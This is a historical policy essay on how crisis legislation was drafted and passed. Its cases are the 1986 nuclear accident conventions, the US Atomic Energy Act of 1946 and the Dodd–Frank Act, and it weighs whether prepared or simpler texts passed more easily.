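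The existing text clearly saved time, but it had not produced a treaty by itself. The notification guidelines had been available for more than a year when the reactor exploded. The United States had made a proposal in 1981, and its expert said in August 1986 that until the last few months the international community "had not been ready to adopt such conventions". A Chatham House study of what crises could do for AI governance attributes the earlier deadlock to Cold War tensions. Those tensions may be part of the explanation, but American and Soviet experts had both attended the 1984 meeting that wrote the notification guidelines. They could agree on the wording before Chernobyl, so the obstacle was unwillingness to be bound by it.

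### A simpler clause that lost

The hardest dispute was over accidents involving nuclear weapons. Seven countries, including France, India and Japan, wanted the notification treaty to cover every nuclear accident that could have serious effects across a border. Their proposed article was a single sentence with no list of facilities. The United States objected on national security grounds to including weapons, and until the day before the final session its expert had instructions to oppose any clause covering them.

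In the compromise, Article 1 lists six kinds of facility and activity, including military reactors but not weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents not on the list. The American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily. Spain had repeatedly threatened to stay out of a treaty without full coverage, but it joined the consensus. India's delegate told the General Conference that the result had "congenital flaws".

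With little time left, governments chose a more complicated rule over a simple one because the complicated one required less of the nuclear powers. This is some of the best evidence against the simplicity advantage. However, it concerns only one article, and the experts could easily understand both versions, so it doesn't show what would happen with a text that most of them could not follow.

The Assistance Convention, the longer of the two treaties, also caused less trouble in the final days. Australia's expert described it as settled while the notification treaty still lacked full support. Luxembourg, which has no reactors but lies close to a large foreign nuclear plant, still objected. Its expert found it unacceptable that a country could cause an accident, help its neighbour deal with the fallout and then bill the neighbour. Luxembourg refused to sign the Assistance Convention that September.

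### Why safety rules took until 1994

The Convention on Nuclear Safety was the first treaty to deal directly with the safety of nuclear power plants. States adopted it in June 1994 after three years of work, according to *Nuclear safety convention opened for signature*, and it entered into force in October 1996. About five of the eight years between Chernobyl and the treaty's adoption therefore passed before work on it began. The treaty has 35 articles, roughly twice as many as either of the 1986 treaties, but that difference is far too small to explain the delay.

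The difference in subject probably explains more. A duty to report an accident requires almost nothing of a government until an accident happens, while safety rules apply to every plant every day and may force a government to pay for repairs or close a reactor. Governments also disagreed about whether to have reactors at all, so they were unlikely to agree quickly on how safe a reactor must be. At the 1986 conference, Austria hoped that other countries would give up nuclear power, India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of it by the end of the century, and China was building its first plants.

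Even after eight years, the duties were soft. The preamble, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), again makes the state with jurisdiction over a plant responsible for its safety, and describes the treaty as a commitment to general safety principles instead of detailed standards. Many articles require a state to take "appropriate steps" towards a goal, such as having enough qualified staff, but let the state decide which steps are appropriate.

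For example, a government must review the safety of its old reactors and make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it can't bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may take into account the country's energy supply and the social and economic effects of closure. A government with an unsafe reactor and no other source of power could therefore keep the reactor running for years without clearly breaking the treaty.

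Under the treaty, governments report on their own plants and question each other's reports at regular meetings. There are no international inspectors. The treaty was also harder to bring into force than the 1986 conventions, because it needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with reactors.

### Short texts and undemanding ones

Treaties that require little change in what a state does, spends or controls are often short because they contain few duties, but a short text can also be demanding, as the rejected clause on weapons was. Conversely, the Assistance Convention's rules on immunities and claims are long, yet states can opt out of the most burdensome ones.

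Brevity was probably not the main reason the 1986 treaties moved so quickly, because the one-sentence clause should then have done better. It must have helped somewhat, since 62 delegations could hardly have negotiated hundreds of pages in four weeks. The treaty with fewer articles also entered into force first, but that may be because it was less burdensome for states.

The effect of prior drafting is harder to separate from the effect of low demands. The guidelines were not binding and were meant for as many states as possible to use, so the text available in 1986 was already mild. The chapter on joint planning offers a partial test. It was already written and only about two pages long, yet the drafters left it out, most likely because of its demands on governments.

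Early agreement among leaders also mattered. Within a month of the accident, governments on both sides of the Cold War wanted international rules, so experts only had to work out the terms. The governments did not, however, agree on binding safety standards.

Nobody had drafted a detailed and demanding treaty in advance, so we can't tell from the record whether one would have passed in 1986. The closest thing was the IAEA's non-binding safety standards, which governments could have used as the basis for a treaty but didn't. Those standards were both technical and costly to follow, and either could explain why governments didn't use them.

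## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

When the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, the War Department already had a draft law for controlling atomic energy after the war. The draft was demanding, unlike the guidelines experts had ready before Chernobyl, because it would have put the whole field under one new commission. President Harry Truman, the army and the government's leading science administrators supported it. Yet Congress dropped it within months and passed a rival bill begun only after the war. Truman signed that bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on August 1, 1946, 360 days after Hiroshima.

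### A bill written in secret

Drafting began in July 1944, when few people outside the bomb project knew it existed. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, wrote a proposal with James Conant and Irvin Stewart for a domestic law. Conant sent it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that September. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, asked for a full bill. Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, two lawyers working for the War Department, had one ready for the committee to review on July 19, less than three weeks before Hiroshima.

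Royall and Marbury built on the 1944 proposal and modelled the new agency on the Manhattan Project, the army programme that made the bomb. Their draft called for nine commissioners, four of them military, who would serve indefinite terms. The president would have limited power to remove them. The commission could take over property, run plants, regulate every form of nuclear energy and write its own security rules. The two lawyers wanted experts to run the field with as little political interference as possible.

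Because of secrecy, few people saw the text, and the public had no part in the process. Royall and Marbury could consult the attorney general only after the bombing, and accounts differ on whether other agencies approved the text. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces an official history, says the affected agencies did. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports surprise in Washington that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had approved it.

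On October 3, 58 days after Hiroshima, Truman asked Congress to act quickly. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the May–Johnson bill the same day.

### Why the prepared bill lost

May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of public hearings, on October 9. The witnesses included Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and both wanted the bill passed. Several physicists and chemists who had worked on the bomb, among them Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, called the single day a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion."

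They also objected to the bill's text. A full-time administrator and deputy would run the agency from day to day, and both could be military officers, so critics expected them to dominate the part-time commissioners. Scientists could go to prison for breaking security rules that the commission would write. In a petition quoted by the National WWII Museum, petitioners from the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories argued that the commission would answer to nobody and could use secrecy to hide its policies from criticism. The bill told the commission to promote science and the general welfare, but the petitioners found no way to enforce those instructions.

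This was a complaint about delegation. The May–Johnson bill, like Paulson's three-page draft of 2008, gave a few officials broad powers and little guidance, and the people subject to their decisions did not trust them.

The scientists disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive. The opponents organised quickly, meeting members of Congress in Washington and founding the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November, with a small office and one secretary. The Chicago group enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor, according to the Nuclear Museum. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, joined the campaign for civilian control.

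May relented slightly and held a second day of hearings on October 18. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that the committee had received a flood of protests and had begun to overhaul the bill.

In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, had already held up the bill. He wanted a joint committee to study atomic energy but failed to get one. Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create its own special committee and became its chairman. This took atomic energy away from the military committees, where the War Department had its closest allies.

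Truman changed sides late in the year. He withdrew his support for the bill after John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave him an analysis of its faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. In a letter to McMahon of February 1, 1946, now in the Truman Library, Truman cited new technical information and the public opinion expressed at the hearings.

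The FAS's *Our History* credits the scientists' federation with an instrumental role in passing the replacement. This is the organisation's account of its own success, so it deserves some caution, but the timing supports it, since May reopened the hearings only after the protests. The campaign also had help from Vandenberg, who had stopped the original bill from moving fast, and from Snyder's office, which gave the president reasons to abandon it.

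The War Department's other difficulty was that nothing forced Congress to hurry. The army could keep running the bomb plants under its wartime arrangements, and did so until the end of 1946. A legislator who asked for another month of hearings in October 1945 risked very little, and rushing the bill mainly persuaded its critics that its sponsors had something to hide. In 2008, by contrast, members of Congress watched the stock market fall while they hesitated over the bank rescue.

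### Writing the replacement

James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers in Snyder's office, wrote most of the new bill, S. 1717, which McMahon introduced on December 20, 1945. Miller's papers include drafts of the legislation, according to the AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946*. McMahon's committee had spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser.

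S. 1717 reached the Senate 136 days after Hiroshima. It replaced the nine part-time commissioners with five full-time civilians and gave more weight to independent research. Brown, a historian of nuclear policy, notes that the original bill also offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries.

Although the prepared text lost, much of the thinking behind it passed, because the two bills had a lot in common. Both created a single commission and gave the government a monopoly on the dangerous materials and the plants that made them. Newman and Miller did not have to persuade anyone of this design, because the War Department had been arguing for it since October.

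McMahon presented the choice between the bills as one between military and civilian control. This was a simplification, since the May–Johnson bill also put a mostly civilian commission in charge on paper. But it worked well as a public question, because a supporter of the Farm Bureau or a women's club could have a firm opinion about civilian control without reading either bill. One of the campaign's organisations called itself the Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy.

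People were using this summary months before the vote, so it is fairly good evidence that a simple question helps a complicated bill. Neither side offered a simpler bill, so we can't tell whether one would have done better.

In a letter of February 1946, Truman endorsed most of S. 1717. He asked for an all-civilian commission, preferably with three members, and for exclusive government ownership of bomb material. He also urged Congress to act with "utmost speed", but Congress took another six months to pass the bill.

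### The spy scandal and the Vandenberg amendment

On February 16, 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector in Canada, had exposed a spy ring. Groves told McMahon's committee in a closed session that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Conservative senators pressed for stricter secrecy. The section of the bill that Newman and Miller had called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

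The committee needed little persuading about secrecy, unlike most other subjects. Time's *The Congress* reported that after five months the senators agreed that the country should keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists insisted that there was no secret to keep. The senators disagreed about who should guard it, and a tentative deal on the commission collapsed.

Groves opposed McMahon's bill because it gave the armed forces so little say and put civilians in charge of finished weapons. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time. Vandenberg's amendment met some of these concerns by creating a Military Liaison Committee, with members chosen by the secretaries of war and the navy.

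The commission had to consult this committee on every matter that the committee considered related to military applications. The officers could make recommendations but could not give the commission orders. If they thought the commission was interfering with their departments' responsibilities, they could appeal to the two secretaries. Either secretary could then take the case to the president, whose decision was final.

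Senators could accept the amendment without agreeing how much influence the military should have, because it set up a procedure for the president to settle each future dispute. Supporters of civilian control kept a commission of five civilians, while the armed forces gained a right to information and a way to appeal the commission's decisions to the president.

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote, without opposition, on June 1. The House passed an amended version on July 20 by 265 to 79. Negotiators from both chambers then removed most of the substantive House amendments, according to Atomic Archive. Patents were among the subjects in dispute, and Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado defended the Senate's strict version in a ninety-minute speech. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, an Atomic Insights blog post hostile to Millikin, takes this account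 from a 1948 article by Miller, who admired the speech.

Both chambers agreed to the final text on July 26. Opposition remained in the House, with 79 votes against, but supporters of the prepared bill had no alternative left that the president would back.

### How the Act worked

The Act has 21 sections. It amends few older laws, so a reader needs less outside knowledge than for the PATRIOT Act. It is hard to follow because its sections depend on each other.

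The term "fissionable material" is the best example. It covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other substance that the commission found capable of releasing substantial energy in a chain reaction. If the commission added a substance, all of it in the country would become government property, and the government would compensate the previous owners. Companies could no longer own plants that made it, apart from small research facilities. Inventors could not enforce patents against anyone who used their inventions to produce it, and data about its production would be secret by default. A legislator had to read sections 4, 5, 10 and 11 together to see that a single finding would have all these effects.

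The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. The first commissioners' terms all expired after two years, and later members served staggered five-year terms. A general manager ran the agency's daily work, and a committee of nine civilians advised on science. The head of the division for military applications had to be a member of the armed forces, a further concession to the military.

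Section 10 created the category of "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret from the start, even if a private researcher had discovered it, whereas government documents usually become secret when an official classifies them. It stayed secret until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

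Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death if a jury recommended it. The scientists had objected to the May–Johnson bill's prison terms of five or ten years (accounts differ). The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes the heavier punishments to last-minute changes. The scientists won civilian control but lost badly on secrecy, one of the issues that had prompted their campaign.

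The Act treated patents for weapons and civilian uses differently. Inventors could no longer patent something useful only in making bombs or fissionable material. Congress revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and required inventors to report such discoveries to the commission, usually within sixty days. Owners kept their patents on civilian inventions, but the commission could declare a patent essential to the public interest. Its licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and courts could not stop them.

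Congress also set up a permanent supervisory body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. All bills on atomic energy went to this committee, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Legislators who felt they didn't understand atomic energy in 1946 could expect some of their colleagues to learn the subject. For the PATRIOT Act, Congress relied on expiry dates instead.

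### What Congress left for others to decide

Congress was unusually frank about what it did not know. It wrote in Section 1 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the social and economic effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that "any legislation will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time." The table lists some of the questions that the Act answered only in part.

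| Question | What Congress settled | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Which materials the government must own | Plutonium and enriched uranium | The commission could add others |
| Which production facilities researchers may keep | Those too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time | The commission judged each facility |
| What scientists may publish | Restricted data stay secret | The commission chose what to release |
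| What safety rules apply | Nothing specific | The commission wrote the standards |
| How many bombs to make | The president must consent at least once a year | The president chose the number |
| Who holds finished bombs | The commission, at first | The president could order their delivery to the armed forces |
| When industry may use atomic energy | Only after a report to Congress and a 90-day wait | The commission reported when a use became practical, and then set the licence terms |
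| How a treaty would change the Act | Any later treaty or agreement that Congress approved would override it | Negotiators had to agree on one |

The last row mattered because the United Nations was debating the Baruch Plan in the same months. Congress could pass a domestic law without waiting to learn whether international control would succeed. The State Department had objected to the War Department's draft in 1945 because it was still seeking an international agreement, and section 8 addressed that concern in a few lines.

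The 90-day wait gave Congress less power than it seems to. After it, the commission could issue licences unless Congress prohibited them by law. A majority opposed to the licences might have had to override a veto, as with the last instalment of the bank rescue.

Congress fought for months over civilian control, but the Act let the president transfer the weapons to the armed forces by order. Truman feared premature military use and kept almost all the bombs with the commission. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly every weapon. According to The President and the Bomb, this part of the law barely changed when Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, so the same provision permitted both arrangements.

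The Act therefore delegated heavily, but so did the bill that failed. Congress accepted the delegation after changing who would receive the power and who would oversee them. The Act required full-time civilian commissioners, let the president remove them for neglect or inefficiency, and had a committee of legislators supervise their work.

### The break with Britain

The most serious harm fell on Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain expected to share the results, and two wartime documents supported this expectation. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 provided for full exchange of scientific research, but it left the exchange of designs for large plants to special arrangements. It also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill went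 further and agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat, unless both sides chose to end it.

In November 1945, Truman signed a memorandum with Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the British and Canadian prime ministers, calling for "full and effective cooperation". Five months later, the three governments could not agree on what the phrase meant.

Section 10 banned any exchange with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The general rule on restricted data blocked much other exchange. In January 1948, the three governments partly got around the law by agreeing on nine areas in which they could exchange information. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, called the Act the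 "inhibiting factor" on any wider exchange.

The United States suffered too. Under an arrangement made in July 1946, it and Britain each received half of the new uranium ore. Britain accumulated far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. American officials reopened talks in late 1947 partly to gain access to Britain's stockpile.

Legislators knew almost nothing about the wartime promises when they passed the Act. Congress discovered them a year later, in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill told the House of Commons that McMahon saw the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy on January 8, 1952 (Hansard, 1954). McMahon reportedly said that if the senators had seen it in time, there would have been no McMahon Act.

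Haste is a poor explanation for the ignorance behind that striking admission. McMahon's committee debated for more than five months and could have debated for a year without learning about an agreement that the executive kept secret. The president knew that the issue was unresolved. Truman recalled in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs that a newspaper printed in 1956, that he received a long protest from Attlee on June 7, 1946, and did not reply immediately because Congress had not finished the bill. Even the Americans who wanted to honour the Hyde Park agreement would have struggled to do so, because their government's copy had gone missing among Roosevelt's papers.

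Better-informed senators probably would not have saved the partnership either. The committee that managed it deadlocked on April 15, 1946, almost seven weeks before the Senate voted. On April 20, Truman wrote to Attlee that the November memorandum did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a plant. Roitto (2015), in a dissertation on British atomic policy, finds that the Americans were reluctant to continue cooperation and inclined to use it to strengthen their own position. The Quebec Agreement was also vague enough for a sceptical senator to read it as narrowly as Truman had read the memorandum.

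The Act turned this reluctance into law, so a later president who wanted to share more had to ask Congress first. Brown observes that by January 1947, when British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, Americans believed the Act had replaced the wartime agreements. Britain might have built a bomb even without the Act, since it had begun planning plutonium production in September 1945.

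Congress allowed private nuclear power in 1954 and fuller nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958. It had written in section 1 of the 1946 Act that it expected to need such revisions, but the one for Britain took twelve years.

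## The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010

Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act to prevent another crisis like the one in 2008. It became law on July 21, 2010, about 22 months after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. It is named after Senator Chris Dodd and Representative Barney Frank, who chaired the main committees that wrote it.

The Act has 16 titles and fills 848 printed pages, compared with 34 pages for the Glass–Steagall Act, the main banking law of 1933 (Dibadj 2011, *Dodd-Frank*). In bill form, with larger type and wider spacing, it ran to more than 2,300 pages, which is the right length to compare with the 451 pages of the bank rescue.

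Opponents of the Dodd–Frank bill had plenty of time to find fault with it, unlike the members of Congress who voted on the USA PATRIOT Act. *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* (Woolley and Ziegler, 2011) cites a count of 788 organisations registered to lobby on the bill, nearly two-thirds of them from outside finance.

### From Lehman to the signing

Barack Obama took office in January 2009 and put economic stimulus and health care ahead of financial reform. On June 17, the Treasury published a white paper with its plan, which included a council to watch for dangers to the whole financial system, a consumer agency and new rules for derivatives. Frank's committee held hearings into the autumn, and the House passed its bill on December 11 with no Republican votes.

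Democrats then lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which left them with 59 votes, one short of the number needed to stop a filibuster. Dodd's committee took up the bill in March 2010, and the Senate passed its version on May 20. Negotiators from both chambers worked on a common text from June 10 to June 29. The House approved it on June 30 and the Senate on July 15, with three Republicans in favour in each chamber. The bill received 60 votes in the Senate, the minimum needed to overcome a filibuster.

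### Was it made under crisis pressure?

By the time the Treasury published its plan, emergency measures had steadied the banks, and Congress did not have to legislate within days. The recession was still doing great harm, with unemployment reaching 10.1 percent in October 2009, but there was no deadline for a banking law. Dodd said early in 2010 that the Senate committee had held 52 hearings on reform in the past year.

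Public anger did more to keep reform politically possible, and another scandal renewed it every few months. In October 2009, Goldman Sachs led investment banks in announcing large bonuses. White House polling soon showed that people thought Obama was too close to Wall Street, and in December he complained on television about "fat-cat bankers". In April 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, charged Goldman with fraud, and polls in May showed strong support for stricter regulation.

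Despite this anger, the public did not follow the bill closely. Woolley and Ziegler found that news coverage and internet searches on financial reform stayed below those on health care, and a *Time* graphic of the major events of 2010 left the Act out.

Some of the pressure was deliberate. Many in Congress wanted a commission to investigate the crisis before they legislated. Frank called this a distraction, and accepted the commission only once it was clear the report would come after the law. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2014) takes this account from Robert Kaiser, a journalist who followed Frank's staff throughout. Frank thought the causes were well understood, but presumably also knew that the Democratic majority and the public anger might not last.

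Dodd–Frank was therefore a crisis law in the sense that the crash made it possible. It shows that a very complicated bill can survive more than a year of scrutiny by well-funded opponents, but it can't show what happens when legislators have only days to decide.

### The consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began as an idea that was lying around, in Friedman's sense. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed it in a short article in 2007. A federal agency already protected people from dangerous household products, and Warren wanted a similar one for mortgages and credit cards. Her longer 2008 article with Oren Bar-Gill was mostly about credit cards. It said little about the agency's structure, only that the agency could be independent or part of an existing regulator.

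In November 2008, the Senate majority leader put Warren on the panel that oversaw the bank rescue, and she became its chair. In January 2009, the panel recommended something close to the agency. Members of both chambers introduced bills to create it in March, and the Treasury adopted the idea in June.

Elite consensus can't explain why the Act passed. In *Dodd-Frank*, Kus (2016) compared testimony from the July 2009 hearings and found that banks opposed the proposed consumer financial protection agency, consumer groups supported it, and existing regulators were divided. A lobbyist for large financial firms said, "our goal is to kill it."

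Kus believes that a split among the banks saved the proposal. Under a compromise, the bureau would enforce its rules only at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while other regulators handled the smaller ones. The small banks, which had influence in nearly every congressional district, then dropped their opposition. Woolley and Ziegler give more credit to Warren and to Americans for Financial Reform, a new coalition of more than 250 consumer and labour groups. The two explanations are compatible, though much of Kus's evidence about the small banks comes from Frank, who was seeking their support at the time.

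The bargaining made the text more complicated. Car dealers won an exemption. Bank regulators won procedures for settling disputes with the bureau and a way to block its rules by a two-thirds vote of the new council. The industry also got rid of one of the simplest ideas in the Treasury's plan, a duty to offer "plain vanilla" loans, which were standard products that customers could easily compare.

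The bureau's most unusual feature, its funding from the Federal Reserve, also came from this process. The House bill would have created a commission that Congress would partly fund. After Republicans objected to the cost of a new agency, the Senate placed the bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Federal Reserve had to fund the bureau but could not interfere in its work. A single director would set the budget, up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, and the president could remove the director only for cause.

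### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of wheat or whether a company repays its debts. Firms made most of these contracts privately, so in 2008 nobody could tell who would lose money if a large bank failed.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), under Brooksley Born, had seen the danger ten years before the crash and proposed in May 1998 to regulate private derivatives. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed the idea, and in 2000 Congress barred federal agencies from acting on it. After the crash, the Treasury reversed its position. Its 2009 plan required standard derivatives to pass through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and cover the loss if either fails to pay.

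Manufacturers such as Caterpillar and Boeing objected because they use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in prices and exchange rates. Business-friendly House Democrats won an exemption for companies using derivatives this way in an October 2009 draft. Gary Gensler, by then chairman of the CFTC, warned that banks could use the exemption to hide much of their trading.

The Senate's version was tougher, partly because of a primary election in Arkansas. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, faced a challenger from the left backed by the state's unions. She responded with an amendment that would force banks to move derivatives trading into separate subsidiaries with their own capital, so that federal deposit guarantees would not support it. The final text let banks keep trading derivatives based on interest rates and currencies. This clause came out of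 the 2010 campaign, though the demand for open, regulated markets was much older.

### The Volcker rule

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks with government-guaranteed deposits from speculating with their own money. Glass–Steagall had once separated ordinary banking from much of the securities business, but no recent American reform plan included a ban on this kind of speculation. A private policy group headed by Volcker recommended limits on it in January 2009. The Treasury gave the idea little space in its white paper, and in October the *New York Times* described Volcker as nearly alone in supporting it.

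Obama adopted the proposal in late December, as the public turned against the bailouts, and announced it in January 2010 with Volcker present. The White House called it the "Volcker Rule" to benefit from the former chairman's reputation. Volcker told the Senate that Obama had made the decision before the Massachusetts election, which took place about two days before the announcement, and Dodd accepted this. Many people had seen the announcement as a response to the election.

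Dodd also complained that the proposal came late and warned against "begging for a 60th vote". The fraud charges against Goldman helped supporters strengthen the rule in May, but in June negotiators did roughly what Dodd had warned against, weakening it to win over Scott Brown, the new Republican senator from Massachusetts. The weakened rule let banks put up to 3 percent of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds.

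### What was ready, and what was left open

The table sorts some of the main parts by when people worked them out.

| Part of the Act | Available before the crash | Added in 2009 and 2010 | Left to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole system | A Treasury plan of March 2008 to make one agency responsible | A council of regulators with ten voting members | Which large firms other than banks need stricter supervision |
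| Consumer bureau | Warren's articles and a similar idea in the 2008 Treasury plan | The director's powers, the funding and the exemptions | Most rules for particular products |
| Derivatives | The CFTC's proposal of 1998 | Clearing houses and Lincoln's amendment | Detailed rules from the CFTC and the SEC |
| Volcker rule | No recent American plan | The ban and its exceptions | Where serving clients ends and speculation begins |
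| Company pay and governance | Requests from the SEC and interest groups | A duty to compare chief executives' pay with that of employees | How to calculate the comparison |

Earlier proposals mostly gave Congress ideas about what kind of agency or market to create. The Treasury and the congressional committees still had to write the provisions, and they had time to do so. The experts who met after Chernobyl, by contrast, began with guidelines that they could turn into treaty articles.

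Congress also had the simpler option of breaking up the largest banks and capping their size, as economists such as Simon Johnson wanted. An angry public could have understood this at once. Two senators offered an amendment to limit bank size, but it failed after the large banks and the Treasury opposed it. As with the rejected clause on nuclear weapons accidents, the simpler proposal was also more demanding. Its defeat shows that simplicity was not enough to overcome powerful opposition, but it does not show that complexity helped the rest of the bill.

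### Romano's Iron Law

Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, calls the usual pattern of American financial legislation an "Iron Law". Congress passes major laws only after a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong. It takes ready-made proposals from advocates with access to legislators and leaves hard questions to agencies. The laws contain mistakes because nobody can predict how markets will change. These mistakes last because the American system makes laws hard to repeal, and each crisis adds new rules on top of the old ones.

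This is close to Friedman's account of ideas lying around, but Romano sees it as a problem because an available idea may become law whether or not it fits the crisis.

The consumer bureau is Romano's main example of a ready-made solution. Iceland, Ireland and Spain had housing crashes without America's market in risky mortgage securities, and Britain's more centralised regulators also failed. Romano concludes that reorganising agencies would not have prevented the crisis. Romano uses the Volcker rule as the example of bad delegation, and quotes Timothy Geithner, Obama's Treasury secretary, who wrote that the trading it restricts "played no meaningful role in the crisis". The Act did little about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that had collapsed in 2008 and that Frank had long defended.

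Legislators also added unrelated measures, such as one that made companies report whether their products contained conflict minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They included the rule on chief executives' pay to secure the vote of its sponsor, Senator Robert Menendez, much as tax breaks had helped the bank rescue pass.

The bureau fits the Iron Law well, although a proposal can be worthwhile without addressing the last crisis. Warren's argument was about people who misunderstood their loans, and its merits would have been the same if Lehman had survived. The Volcker rule fits less well because it was not ready-made in 2008.

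Congress left hundreds of rules to agencies even after 22 months and dozens of hearings. This is the larger difficulty for the idea that Congress delegates because it must act before it understands the problem. If that were the reason, the extra time should have led it to settle more of the questions itself.

Romano also grants that Dodd–Frank was unusual. Crisis laws tend to pass with support from both parties, as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounting did in 2002, but Dodd–Frank passed almost entirely on Democratic votes. The Democrats' large majorities explain why Frank could ignore House Republicans, though not why the party wrote this bill instead of one that broke up the banks.

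Woolley and Ziegler have a better explanation of the Act's contents. They argue that leaders wanted to stay on good terms with Wall Street and to satisfy activists, so they kept most existing agencies and firms in place but gave regulators strong new powers. Public anger explains much of the difference between the Treasury's cautious plan and the final Act, including the Volcker rule.

### Why Congress delegated with time to spare

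Dodd admitted, "No one will know until this is actually in place how it works." *Is Dodd-Frank the Biggest Law Ever?* (McLaughlin, Sherouse et al., 2020) quotes this as a sign that the law was too complex to understand. That uncertainty is also a fair reason to delegate to agencies, which have more staff and information than Congress and can change a rule more easily than Congress can change a law.

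Delegation can also end a deadlock, as Dibadj explains. Suppose legislators can choose a strict rule, a mild rule or no rule, and they fall into three equal groups:

- One group prefers strict to mild, and mild to none.
- Another prefers mild to none, and none to strict.
- The last prefers none to strict, and strict to mild.

Two-thirds of legislators would choose a strict rule over a mild one, two-thirds a mild rule over none, and two-thirds no rule over a strict one. Every option loses to another, so voting can't settle the matter. A vague law that tells an agency to decide can still pass, because each group may hope to get its way later.

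Dibadj suspects a worse motive for delegation in this case. Financial firms hired more than 3,000 lobbyists, by one estimate, and delegation let them fight each question first in Congress and then before regulators, with fewer people watching. Congress also ordered studies of awkward subjects. For example, bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to rate them generously. Congress asked for reports on alternatives but left the practice in place.

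In the mortgage rules, Congress postponed a dispute over how much cash a home buyer should need, and the same interests then took it up with the regulators. Congress required firms selling mortgage securities to keep 5 percent of the risk, unless the loans were of a safer kind that regulators would define. In 2011, regulators proposed that safer loans should need a 20 percent down payment. Legislators, the housing industry, consumer advocates and community groups all objected, and the final rule of 2014 had no down-payment requirement. Because consumer groups also wanted the looser rule, the outcome was not simply a victory for business.

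### Writing the rules

The law firm Davis Polk counted 398 rules that the Act required. Romano reports that by July 2014, four years after the Act passed, agencies had finished 52 percent of them and had not yet proposed 24 percent. All 280 of the Act's deadlines had passed, and agencies had missed 45 percent of them. By July 2016, agencies had finished 274 of 390 required rules, or 70 percent, according to McLaughlin and colleagues. The totals of required rules differ slightly because it isn't always clear what counts as a separate requirement.

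The Volcker rule was among the slowest to be finished. Congress banned banks from speculating but let them trade for clients, and five agencies had to write a test to distinguish the two. This was difficult because a bank that serves clients in the bond market keeps a stock of bonds to sell to them, and if prices rise before a client appears, the bank profits just as a speculator would. The agencies issued the final rule, which was more than nine hundred pages long, in December 2013, about two years later than Congress had planned. Within about a month, they had to add an exception for certain securities because the rule would have forced small and medium-sized banks to record large losses.

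The public took part, but not very effectively. The new council received more than 8,000 comments on the Volcker rule before the agencies proposed a text, and 6,550 were essentially the same letter. Banks and their lawyers wrote most of the detailed ones. Still, by January 2011, long before the rule existed, several large banks had decided to close their speculative trading desks. Sceptics suspected that the banks had only moved the traders to other departments.

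Small banks gained less from their bargain over the consumer bureau than they may have expected. McLaughlin and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 200 banks in which about 90 percent said their compliance costs had risen.

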